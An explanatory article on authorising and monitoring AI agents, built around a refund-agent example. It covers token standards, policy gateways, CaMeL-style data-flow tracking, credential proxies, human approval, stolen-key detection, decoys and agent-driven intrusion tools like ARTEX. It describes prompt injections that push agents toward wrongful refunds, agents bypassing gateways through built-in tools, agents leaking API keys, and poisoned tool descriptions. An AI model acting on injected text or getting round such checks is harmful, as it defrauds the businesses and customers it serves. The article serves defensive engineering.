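The standard doesn't require the login server to narrow a token's permissions. If the shop's policy is too loose, an exchange can return a token with the same permissions as the old one. MCP's core specification also doesn't require a token to name the acting agent. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a newer specification, as an attempt to ensure that permissions shrink as agents pass work along.

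### Tokens bound to a key

Both example tokens would work for anyone who copied them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth standard from 2023, prevents this by tying a token to a cryptographic key pair. The refund agent's software creates a public key and a matching private key, which it never shares. When it requests a token, it signs a short message with the private key, and the login server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.

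For each later request, the software signs a new message that contains the method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The order service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint. Somebody who copied the token from a log has no private key and can't sign a valid message. A thief who also copied a signed message could use it only for the same method and address and for a short time, and the order service can refuse a number it has already seen. But the signature does not cover the body of the request, so it wouldn't protect the amount of a refund.

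The benefit of a key-bound token depends on where the private key is stored. METR's attacker got an agent to reveal its API key. A key-bound token would have been useless to the attacker, as long as the agent couldn't also read the private key. In the Salesloft Drift theft, binding would have helped only if Drift had kept its private keys somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. A security chip can stop malware from copying the key, but malware running on the machine may still be able to use the chip to sign.

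NIST recommends DPoP to protect both people and programs against many kinds of token theft. MCP's core specification still has clients send ordinary bearer tokens, so the shop can rely on key binding only where its own software and the service both support it.

### Where the standards stand

Much of the technology comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The standards for PKCE, token exchange, issuer names and DPoP are finished. But the July MCP specification requires authorisation servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which it cites as a draft, and it cites the first draft of the standard for client metadata documents. The IETF's OAuth group adopted the ID-JAG as a work item only in September 2025, according to gentic.news. NIST describes WIMSE, a project to make program identities work across different systems, as still emerging.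 Developers who build on these drafts may have to change their software later.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper made up largely of questions. The questions include whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme entry for a talk at the Identiverse conference.

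In November the NCCoE was still collecting comments and described the project as a potential one on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the page now uses in place of AI.) NIST had published a second post on agent identity in October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

NIST's work on tokens in general is further along. On 15 September, it finalised guidelines on protecting them (NIST, 2026). The guidelines advise US federal agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for APIs (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

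The proposed NCCoE project would show companies how to manage their own agents with products they can already buy. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The refund shop will meet such agents when customers send their own AI assistants to ask for refunds. If a customer has given an assistant their password, the shop may be unable to tell the assistant from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking at credentials that would tie an assistant to its user, but NIST describes that work as in its early phases.

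## Deciding whether each call is allowed

The refund agent's token identifies the agent, names Maria as the person it acts for, and carries the scope `refunds:create`. That scope specifies a kind of action but no amount, charge or reason, so it allows a $400 refund for a working coffee machine as well as a $10 refund for the broken mug. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* that a scope sets out what a program may ever do, not what it should do for the current request.

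The refund agent's model fills in the refund amount itself, whereas an ordinary refund program takes it from the order. The shop therefore has to set limits on the amount outside the model.

### A check outside the model

The shop can put a separate program between the model and its tools. The program checks every proposed call against a set of limits, then executes it, refuses it or asks a person. Surapani and colleagues base this design on complete mediation, an old security principle that requires a system to check each access when it happens instead of relying on a check made at the start. An instruction to the model, such as "never refund more than $100", can't replace the check, because a prompt injection may override the instruction.

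The check can only block calls that pass through it. Kodathala put the rules in a gateway on a separate machine that the agent had no credentials for, then tested two agent programs that still had built-in tools for running commands, opening files and using the web. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. The shop therefore has to close every other route to the payments API.

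The check should also refuse a call when it can't load its rules, unlike the LiteLLM login that let callers in after an error. The drawback is that a fault in the check stops all refunds until somebody repairs it.

### Four limits on one refund

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs. For an agent, the shop can apply this to each call separately:

permitted calls = shop's policy ∩ user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ needs of the current task

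The symbol ∩ means that a call must be on all four lists. One list isn't enough because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a user may ask for something the organisation forbids, and an organisation may offer a tool that this particular user has no right to use. The limits for the broken mug might look like this:

| Source of the limit | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's policy | Up to $500 | Original card or store credit |
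| Maria's rights | Up to $200 | Original card or store credit |
| Agent's rights | Up to $100 | Original card |
| Current task | Up to $10 | The card that paid for the mug |
| **All four together** | **Up to $10** | **The card that paid for the mug** |

The amount is the smallest of the four: min(500, 200, 100, 10) = 10.

Suppose the fake finance note contains a request for a $400 refund on the coffee machine. The shop's policy would allow the refund, but Maria's limit and the agent's limit both block it. A request for a transfer to an outside bank account would be blocked because of the recipient.

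Suppose the same customer also bought a $60 kettle, and the refund requested in the note is for that. The shop's policy, Maria's rights and the agent's rights all permit the refund, so only the task's limit can stop it. The shop can write down the other three limits once and rarely change them, but the task's limit is different for every email, so it has to be worked out each time.

### Fixed rules before each call

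The simplest check uses rules written in advance. Uchibeke gives the example of a refund policy that requires each call to state an amount, a currency and a reason code. The check refuses the call if the amount exceeds the agent's limit, if the agent isn't allowed to use that currency, or if the reason isn't on the approved list.

No model takes part in the decision, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer. A hostile email can change the call the agent makes, but not the rules. The guarantee assumes that the agent's software sends every call to the check, that nobody has stolen the key that signs the agent's permissions, and that the rules are right. The check takes a median of 53 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the tool may take several seconds.

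In Uchibeke's public contest, where people tried to talk a banking agent into making transfers, 74.6% of attempts succeeded under the permissive rules and none of 879 under the strictest. The strictest rules permitted no actions and set a spending limit of $0, so no transfer could pass whatever the model did. The contest confirms that a fooled model can't get past the check, but not that an agent can do useful work under rules strict enough to stop attackers. Uchibeke, whose company develops the software, reports no figures for legitimate tasks.

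Two other tests give some idea of how much these checks interfere with legitimate work. Both used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while reading text that may contain attacks. In the banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven calls that attackers had induced, along with one legitimate payment to a new recipient. A simpler defence that marks untrusted text for the model let two attacks through. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that limits what agents can delegate to each other, and reports that task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

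Rules that check each call separately miss harm that builds up over many calls. An agent with a limit of $100 per refund can issue ten $100 refunds, and each one passes. Uchibeke plans to add running totals in a later version, and Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems. Keeping a total is harder when several agents share it. If two of them check the day's total at once, both may find enough left for one more refund, so the check has to reserve the money before allowing either call.

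### Certificates derived from the request

Zhu and Wang try to work out the task's limit automatically. Their gateway turns each request into a short-lived certificate, a record of what this request justifies. For the mug it might contain the following:

```json
{
  "actions": ["read", "refund"],
  "charge": "ch_1042",
  "max_amount": 1000,
  "expires_in_seconds": 300
}
```

A request then goes through these steps:

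1. The gateway takes the message of a logged-in user. It leaves out attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's memory, because an attacker may have written them.
2. A classifier, which can be a set of rules or a language model, turns the message into a certificate.
3. The gateway hides the tools that the certificate doesn't cover. An agent asked to summarise records never sees the export tool.
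4. The model proposes a call.
5. The gateway checks the call against the agent's ordinary permissions and then against the certificate. If the user asked for an entry of 23.50, a call with 2350 fails.
6. The gateway runs the call, refuses it, asks the user a question, or saves it as a draft for a person to review.

Hiding tools isn't enough by itself, because a model can pass the wrong amount to a tool the task needs. For a request such as "find the duplicates and delete the one I choose", the gateway first issues a certificate for reading. It issues another for deletion only after the user has picked a record.

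A certificate can only take permissions away, so even a badly wrong classifier can't give the agent more than its ordinary permissions allow. The guarantee that the agent stays within the user's request is weaker. It holds only if the certificate matches what the user asked for, each tool does nothing beyond its description, and every call goes through the gateway.

The refund agent poses another problem because its work starts with a stranger's email. Maria's standing instruction to handle the day's refunds is trustworthy but far too broad to set a ten-dollar limit. The shop could have customers log in and select an item from their order history. The gateway would then take the charge, the price and the card from the shop's records, and nothing in the email could change them. A dishonest customer could still select the coffee machine and lie about it.

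### What Zhu and Wang's trials found

One set of tests had 176 synthetic tasks, of which 102 were ordinary and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. The researchers wrote the certificates for these themselves. Without certificates, in all 74 cases the gateway either left an unnecessary high-risk tool visible or accepted a call that went beyond the request. With certificates, this never happened. But nothing unsafe ran in either condition, because the underlying gateway already turned risky changes into drafts. The agent completed 44 of the 102 ordinary tasks outright, with or without certificates.

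In the harder test, three open-weight language models wrote the certificates and proposed the calls. Each model attempted 34 tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials.

| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary tasks** | **108** |
| Completed outright | 0 |
| Saved as a draft for review | 36 |
| Invalid call | 68 |
| Question to the user | 4 |
| **Attacks and ambiguous requests** | **198** |
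| Unsafe action carried out | 0 |
| Unsafe draft accepted | 40 |
| No action or draft accepted | 158 |

The absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence, because the system didn't complete any ordinary tasks either. Zhu and Wang also ran no matching trials without certificates, so how much the certificates contributed is unknown. The 40 unsafe drafts are more informative. In 24, the call specified a larger amount than the user asked for, and the certificate had no usable limit to catch it. In the other 16, a poisoned tool description led the model to present a deletion as the creation of a record.

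A separate test with 55 requests per model shows why the limits were missing. The models identified the right kind of action, such as creating something, for 73% to 85% of requests, but identified the right records for only 18% to 58%.

Zhu and Wang then applied stricter rules to the recorded trials. Unsafe drafts fell from 40 to none, but useful drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. The researchers designed these rules after studying the failures, so the result on new tasks would probably be worse.

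### Authorisation and alignment

Uchibeke calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers and users intend.

The coffee machine example supports this claim. The agent's $100 limit holds no matter how persuasive the fake note is, and the shop can lower the limit by editing a number, without waiting for a better model.

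The kettle refund is a counterexample. To refuse it, a program has to determine that the task was about the mug, and if it uses a language model to do so, the decision again depends on how well a model understands text. In Uchibeke's own contest, too, most of the protection at the permissive level came from the model's training. The model declined to propose a transfer in 202 of 788 attempts, while the rules stopped 5 of the 586 calls that reached them.

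The claim is therefore right about limits a company can write down beforehand, but too strong as a general statement. Zhu and Wang's results suggest that the task's limit is now the bottleneck. This is less of a problem for refunds, where an order record contains the price and the card, than for an assistant asked to "sort out this customer's complaint".

### Tracking where data came from

A shop can avoid some of this guesswork by controlling which text may influence which part of a call. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

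A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values from it. The interpreter that runs the program labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the rules.

For the refund agent, the program might be:

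```python
email = read_email(ticket)
item = quarantined_model("Which item is broken?", email)
order = find_order(verified_customer)
refund(order.charge_for(item), order.price_of(item))
```

The fake finance note reaches only the quarantined model. It can change the value of `item`, but it can't add another call, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email. Nikolaou and colleagues give a typical rule for payments, under which neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. This rule blocks a payment to a bank account number that an attacker wrote into the email.

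That rule would also block the legitimate refund. A value computed from untrusted data is itself untrusted, and the charge and the price both depend on `item`, which came from the email. The shop would need an exception that allows the email's contents to determine which of the customer's own purchases is refunded, and that exception would allow the kettle refund again. Data-flow tracking can ensure that the refund goes to the customer's card and that the amount is the price of something the customer bought, but it can't establish which item is broken.

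The labels also protect private data. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its level of trust. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Suppose Anna and the staff may read Anna's address, while Ben and the staff may read Ben's email. Only the staff may read a text based on both, so the check blocks the agent from sending it to Ben. This would stop the theft of another customer's address even if the model had followed injected instructions.

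### What data-flow tracking assumes, and what it costs

These guarantees assume that the user's request is honest, the tools work as intended and the labels are correct. Labels are hard to get right. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) points to a gap in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false, then changes it to true if an email mentions a lawyer. If the email doesn't mention one, the second assignment never runs and CaMeL doesn't label `urgent` as untrusted, although its value still depends on the email's contents.

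Such defences can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss at up to 30% on AgentDojo. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, report a smaller loss for a system that hides sensitive data from the model and executes only the exact request that a policy has approved. With an older model, GPT-4o mini, the system cut successful AgentDojo attacks from 198 of 629 to 4, and completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 68 without any defence.

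In tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 ordinary tasks with the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL and their extension of it both blocked another 17, although none contained an attack. In 22 more, the model's program didn't do what the user wanted, whichever system was used. A stronger model would probably reduce these failures.

Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because leading models now resist its attacks without any defence. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weaker evidence for a defence than it used to be, but it still matters if a defence stops an agent from completing ordinary tasks. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), each of two data policies brought the success rate of AgentDojo attacks below 1%. But with one of the policies, the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks than the 83.7% completed with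 a much simpler defence, which just repeats the user's request to the model.

CaMeL has to plan ahead, which also makes it awkward for long tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where nobody can predict which window will open next. Plans for these agents averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

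### Ways to recover from a blocked call

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the model an example of the violation, and the model can try again. In a test with seven unsafe plans for handling security alerts, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed the plans to go beyond what CaMeL's rules can express, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary use. CaMeLoT can also reject safe programs because it considers paths through loops that would not actually occur.

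In many tracking systems, an agent that has read one untrusted email counts as untrusted from then on, so it can't use the refund tool again. APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, avoids this by letting the agent open a temporary copy of itself to read the email. The copy can return only answers in a fixed form, such as a ticket number or a choice from a list, before APPA discards it. It therefore can't pass on a fake note from the finance team, though it can still return a wrong ticket number.

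No attacks succeeded against APPA in 1,320 test runs with three models, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the test and the model. On a set of long business tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% with the full system, 35% without APPA's suggestions for getting past a block, and 56.5% without the temporary copies. No attacks succeeded when either feature was removed. Much of the usual drop in task completion thus seems to come from leaving the agent with no permitted way to continue. These results come from repeated runs of 44 task designs, so they cover a narrower range of tasks than the number of runs suggests.

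### Keeping credentials away from the model

An agent that holds the key to the payments API can bypass all of these checks by calling the API directly. A separate service can hold the key instead. The agent sends its request without a credential and names the connection it wants to use, for example "payments". The service adds the credential only if the request is going to the address that belongs to that connection. An attacker who persuades the agent to reveal everything it has, as METR's attacker did, then finds no key.

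In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's service, which attaches API keys to an agent's outgoing requests. On 27 September 2026, they ran code where an agent's code would run and looked for credentials in the environment variables, 12 likely file locations and the headers of outgoing requests. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, to check whether the service would send the key to the wrong recipient. A call to GitHub worked without the code ever holding a key, and all 16 checks had the expected result.

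Sixteen checks on one product test whether it works but don't prove that it is secure. The researchers didn't test redirects, in which the correct address forwards the request elsewhere, or what would happen if an approved destination were compromised. They also didn't measure whether tasks were completed. One of their two connections failed because the service put the key in a header, while the economic data provider expected it in the web address. No key leaked, but an agent that needed the data couldn't have retrieved it until somebody fixed the setting.

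The service doesn't limit what the agent does with its access. If the payments key permits refunds of any amount, the service will still attach the key to an injected request for a $400 refund. Kenney and colleagues scored the risks before and after adding the service, on a scale up to 25. The risk from pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgement, but it makes sense that the first risk fell more than the second.

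In the strongest arrangement, the program that checks the call also holds the key. A call that bypasses the check then has no key, so the payments company refuses it. Kodathala's gateway can work this way, and so does SecureClaw, where only one trusted component can reach the outside API. SecureClaw also limits the private data the model sees. When an agent handles an invoice, the model sees a reference such as "INV_42" and a short summary, and the trusted component inserts the real document when it sends the email. The model needs some details to plan, so the shop must still decide which ones to include in the summary.

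### Asking a person

When no rule can settle whether a call is allowed, the check can send it to an employee. In an example from Kravchenko and colleagues, the check stops a refund call and reports that it needs a manager's approval. The manager's decision applies only to that call.

The approval must cover the exact request. In SecureClaw, the gateway computes a keyed fingerprint of the complete request, including the recipient, the arguments and the session. The component that executes the call computes the fingerprint again and refuses if anything has changed or if the approval has already been used. Unlike a DPoP signature, the fingerprint protects the amount of a refund, so if Maria approves $10 for the mug, the agent can't use that approval to refund $60 for the kettle.

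Approvals take time, and data-flow tracking can reduce how many an agent needs. Kolluri and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, argue that comparisons based only on completed tasks miss this benefit. They counted how many approvals agents would need on the AgentDojo benchmark. A basic tracking system cut the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks, because it requested approval only for calls it couldn't show to be safe. Their own agent, Prudentia, which plans around the rules, cut the number by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier tracking system.

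Prudentia can also prompt a person to approve data instead of calls. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy, and the agent does all ten without asking again. This works much better for a colleague's to-do list than for a customer's letter. An employee who skims the email about the mug and marks it as trustworthy also approves the fake finance note further down.

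These counts assume that people approve the right calls, but no people took part in the tests. A person who sees the same dialogue fifty times a day may stop reading it. Invariant Labs reported that many users choose "Always Allow", but did not measure this. Kravchenko and colleagues mention approval fatigue and cite a 2013 field study of browser security warnings, but leave studying it in agents to future work. Zhu and Wang warn that an attacker could deliberately flood reviewers with drafts, but they had no real reviewers either. People who supervise agents could plausibly approve calls out of habit, though there is little direct evidence of how common this is. The risk matters a great deal for a design like Zhu and Wang's, in which 40 unsafe drafts reached the review step.

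The shop can at least reduce the number of approval requests by requiring approval only for refunds over $50. Suppose it handles 300 refunds a day, 30 of them over $50, and each approval takes 20 seconds. Approving every refund would take 100 minutes a day, while approving only the larger ones would take 10. An attacker who learns the threshold will ask for $49, so the shop also needs a daily cap on unreviewed refunds.

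The approval screen should take the item, the price and the card from the shop's records. The model's explanation is less reliable, because an injected note can shape it. The shop could also measure how often staff approve requests out of habit by adding an occasional test request that is clearly wrong, such as a refund for an item the customer never bought. If staff approve three out of ten of these, the shop should expect them to miss a similar share of real attacks, and perhaps more, since an attacker will try to make the request look right.

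## Detecting and stopping misuse

Some wrongful refunds will get past the checks and the people who approve them, and a key will probably leak eventually. The shop's losses then depend on how soon somebody notices and how completely they cut off the attacker.

### What to record about each call

An ordinary web server log lists the time, the caller's address, the endpoint and the status code. For the kettle refund requested in the fake finance note, it would show a successful request from the refund agent's machine, exactly as it would for an honest refund. To work out what happened, the shop needs a record more like this:

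```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T12:04:31Z",
  "user": "maria",
  "agent": "refund-agent",
  "token_id": "tok_7f3a",
  "tool": "create_refund",
  "arguments": { "charge": "ch_1042", "amount": 1000 },
  "instruction_origin": ["email 88213"],
  "decision": "allowed: under $50",
  "result": "succeeded"
}
```

The first fields show whose authority the call used. If the token is stolen, the shop can search the log for its identifier and list every call the thief made with it. The arguments distinguish a $10 refund from a $400 one, since both use the same tool name. The log should also include refused calls, since a run of refusals may be the first sign that somebody is testing the limits.

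The origin of the instruction is the hardest field to fill in, because the model's explanation is unreliable. The agent's software can instead record which emails, pages and tool results were in the conversation at the time. An investigator might then have to read only three emails instead of the whole day's mail.

Logs become a target when they contain secrets. A developer who records whole requests to make debugging easier also records the credential in each header, and often more people can read the logs than are authorized to use that credential. Attackers make similar mistakes. ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents do most of the hacking, came with a control panel that was open to the internet by default. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) uses one operator's leaked logs to examine an attack from both the attacker's and the target's side.

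The shop can log a token's identifier instead of the token, and an email's number instead of its text. It should also send the log to a separate system where the agent can add entries but can't change them. Sugue (2026) reports in *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* that an intruder on one of Amazon's decoy servers deleted files after finishing.

### Signs of a stolen key

Calls made with a stolen API key may differ from the owner's in cost, number, location or order, but all four signs can fail. For example, METR didn't notice about $600,000 worth of extra model use after its key was stolen in March 2026, and it gives three reasons why.

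One reason was that METR's credits were free, so spending had no natural limit, and METR could not set one on keys of this kind. A company that is invoiced monthly has a milder version of the problem, because the bill may arrive weeks after the theft.

Token volume failed as a warning sign because METR's own evaluations use so many tokens. Staff who tested unreleased models were also used to odd rate-limit errors, many of them unrelated to heavy use. The refund agent would be easier to monitor because it makes a fairly steady number of calls. But a patient thief can stay below any sensible threshold, as the one in Wiz's Case A did by making at most 120 calls a day for the first four days.

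METR's remaining reason was that not all users could see rate-limited requests on its internal dashboard, so someone who did wonder about the errors might not have been able to look into them.

METR doesn't mention location. Its researcher was running agents on a personal server, so an unfamiliar address might not have stood out anyway. Attackers can rent addresses. In a campaign that McCarthy and Ramati tracked, almost every request came through a different home or internet provider connection, and the attackers used more than 220 addresses against a single target. Blocking known bad addresses does little against this. The shop can do better by restricting the key to its own servers' addresses, if the model provider offers that setting.

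The order of API calls can reveal a thief who has stolen a key but doesn't yet know what it gives access to. An agent that handles refunds reads an email, searches the orders and issues a refund. A thief using its key checks whether the key works, lists the models and looks up the usage limits. The agent never needs to look up usage limits, so even one such call should trigger an alert. Checking the order of calls doesn't help against prompt injection, because a tricked agent makes its usual calls in their usual order.

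Sensitive detectors also tire the staff who review their alerts. Suppose the refund agent makes 3,000 calls a day and a detector wrongly flags one in 200. Staff then get 15 false alarms a day and may stop reading alerts before the first real one arrives. After the theft, METR worked to eliminate such "noise" alerts while increasing its monitoring.

### What a delay costs

METR lost $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, which is about $29,000 a day or $1,200 an hour. If the thief used the key at a constant rate, a limit or alert would have changed the loss like this:

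| Control | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| None | $600,000 |
| $5,000 daily limit, but nobody investigates | $105,000 |
| $5,000 daily limit, and METR revokes the key the first day | $5,000 |
| Alert after one hour, but METR revokes the key 16 hours later | $20,000 |
| Alert after one hour, and METR revokes the key an hour later | $2,400 |

Actual use was presumably less even. A $5,000 limit might also have interrupted METR's own evaluations, so METR would have needed a higher limit or separate keys for small and large projects. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

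The thief in Case A made 800,000 calls in thirty hours, or about 27,000 an hour. If an alert had come after one hour and the owner had revoked access an hour later, the thief would have made about 53,000 calls, 93% fewer. With a limit of 10,000 calls a day, the thief would have reached the first day's limit in about 22 minutes. Thirty hours can span parts of three calendar days, so the limit would have allowed at most 30,000 calls, under 4% of the actual number.

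An hourly alert is too slow for some thefts. The developer with the idle Gemini prototype lost about $6,000 in 40 minutes, and only an automatic limit could have stopped that in time. But a limit also lets a thief stop the refund agent by using up the day's allowance. Separate keys for the refund agent, the developers and any tests, each with its own limit, would keep one leak from stopping all three.

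### Rate limits

A spending limit caps the total, while a rate limit caps the speed. In a common design, each customer has a bucket of B permits that refills at r permits a second. Every call uses one permit, and the service refuses calls while the bucket is empty, usually with status code 429. Over t seconds, a customer can make at most

B + r × t

calls. With a bucket of 100 permits and a refill of one a second, the thief in Case A could have made 108,100 calls in thirty hours instead of 800,000. The refund agent, at 3,000 calls a day, would hardly notice this limit. A rate limit alone still leaves the thief a lot of free computing, so the shop needs a daily limit as well.

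Spreading calls across regions weakens a rate limit if each region has its own bucket. With five regions, the maximum becomes 5 × (B + r × t), or 540,500 calls in this example. In Case A, where the key could use Amazon's global routing, Amazon refused only about 6% of the calls. That was still around 48,000 refusals, or 1,600 an hour, so an alert on refused calls could have warned the owner soon after the heavy use began. The owner could also have blocked regions it didn't need and counted calls from all regions together.

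Callers can get around request limits tied to an IP address or user agent by changing either one. Providers also struggle to spot distillation when a company spreads it over thousands of accounts.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks real but serves only to raise an alarm. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a test in which a small group of decoy servers offered AWS credentials in their settings files. Anyone who used one triggered an alert, and a policy on the account denied access to the models.

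On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Ten seconds later it tried 19 times to use Amazon's cheapest text model, and AWS refused every attempt. Over six days, machines with the same pattern of behaviour took 52 or 53 sets (the post gives both figures). A theft on 3 September also led to an attempt within ten seconds. The post doesn't give the delay for every set, so ten seconds may not be typical. A separate operator made 34 calls in one second, including checks on how many emails the account could send.

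The thieves were looking for AI keys in particular. Their software requested coding assistants' settings files and OpenAI and Anthropic credentials. Each run used between 43 and 473 false names, many of them the names of AI companies' web crawlers, so that rate limits would treat one scan as many unrelated visitors. A website can detect a fake GrokBot, for example, by checking whether its IP address is in the range the crawler's owner publishes.

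Decoys give few false alarms because no legitimate program needs them. By comparison, a detector that wrongly flags one in 200 legitimate calls produces 15 false alarms from 3,000 such calls. Decoys' false alarms are mostly accidents, such as an employee trying an unfamiliar key or the shop's own security scanner testing it. If the refund agent can read the decoy, the model might also try it while looking for a way past an error, but the shop would want to know about that.

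A decoy key catches only thieves who try to use it. It would miss someone who steals a real key from a supplier or tricks the agent into issuing a refund. By the time the alert goes off, the thief may be testing the real keys from the same file, so the alert should cause the system to replace every key stored with the decoy.

### Attackers who use agents

ARTEX, the framework with the open control panel, appeared on GitHub in July 2026. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of specialised agents turns it into commands and runs them. ARTEX has no model of its own, so operators connect it to one through an API, most often a cheap DeepSeek model, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse,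 but copies and a paid version remain available.

The FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers have used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions, taking personal information about some 67,000 people. A compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service exposed more than 2,250 further customer accounts. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google in which attackers used agents to break into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass credential theft in less than six hours.

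Many unrelated people use ARTEX, so McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating all traces of it as one campaign. The campaign they tracked reached more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November, though they are more certain of the link in some cases than in others. The operator tried stolen keys, open storage, sign-up pages and password resets. In one victim's systems, the operator used stolen credentials for private code to reach secrets in the software that builds and releases the code, and from there reached the cloud.

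Attackers also find new systems quickly. The median time before someone tried an AI-specific exploit on a new Amazon decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, according to Sugue. The fastest attempt came after 87 seconds. A developer who puts a model server online and plans to add a login a few hours later may be attacked before then.

### Observed speed and inferred autonomy

Investigators usually see only the API calls and have to infer whether a person, a script or an AI agent chose them. One of Amazon's decoys was an MCP server with fake tools, including one that returned false cloud credentials. A visitor requested the list of tools and called the credentials tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions. It tested the credentials within ten seconds, explored storage and user accounts, and tried five ways to send data out. In all, it carried out 94 actions in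 12.7 minutes without a syntax error.

Amazon infers from these observations, with moderate confidence, that the visitor was an autonomous agent. Antipov (2026) reports in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* that about a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart, and that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed tactics. The speed rules out a person typing each command. Amazon reasons that an ordinary script wouldn't have known how to call unfamiliar tools. The pauses fit a model planning its next step, but they would also fit a person who chose the tactics and let software carry them out.

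Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reports 56 AWS calls in 141 milliseconds during another intrusion. That is about 400 calls a second, so software clearly sent them, but a simple script can be just as fast. The intrusion involved eight identities in four accounts and lasted 16 days, so the defenders had time to notice it even though bursts of calls took only milliseconds.

Evidence from the attackers' side is more direct. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) draws on operators' control panels, where attackers set a goal and left agents to pursue it, often with very little involvement. The company found 1,608 live panels on the public internet. Operators who leave their panels open may be less skilled than others, so this sample might not represent the most dangerous ones. On another Amazon decoy, a model server, somebody assigned tasks such as password guessing to a team of agents and created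 a chat channel where they could share results. The instructions passed through the decoy, so no inference from timing was needed.

People remain involved even in large campaigns. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike on a group linked to China that attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. A human operator directed the agents, which shared what they learned and changed course when blocked. "Autonomous" accurately describes the individual commands in such an attack, but it is misleading as a description of how targets are chosen.

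### Responding before a person is awake

The agent on Amazon's MCP decoy had finished in less time than an employee might need to wake up, log in and read the alert. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, therefore advises organisations to revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and to have people review the activity afterwards. ("Super intelligence" is the notice's term for AI.)

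The notice lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly found credentials as signs of an agent. Some attackers are easier to spot. ARTEX traffic may contain the word "artex", and McCarthy and Ramati found that agents put words such as "pentest" in user names and cloud resource names. Ordinary detection rules caught much of this activity. However, attackers can remove these words, and stolen credentials make many of the calls look like normal business. Amazon executives say in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces.

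Automatic revocation can do harm when the alarm is false. If an unusually busy Monday makes the shop's software revoke the payments key, nobody gets a refund until staff issue a new one. An attacker could also trigger the alarm on purpose. The response should depend on how reliably the warning sign indicates misuse. Use of a decoy key justifies immediate revocation, while twice the normal number of refunds justifies pausing larger refunds and messaging Maria.

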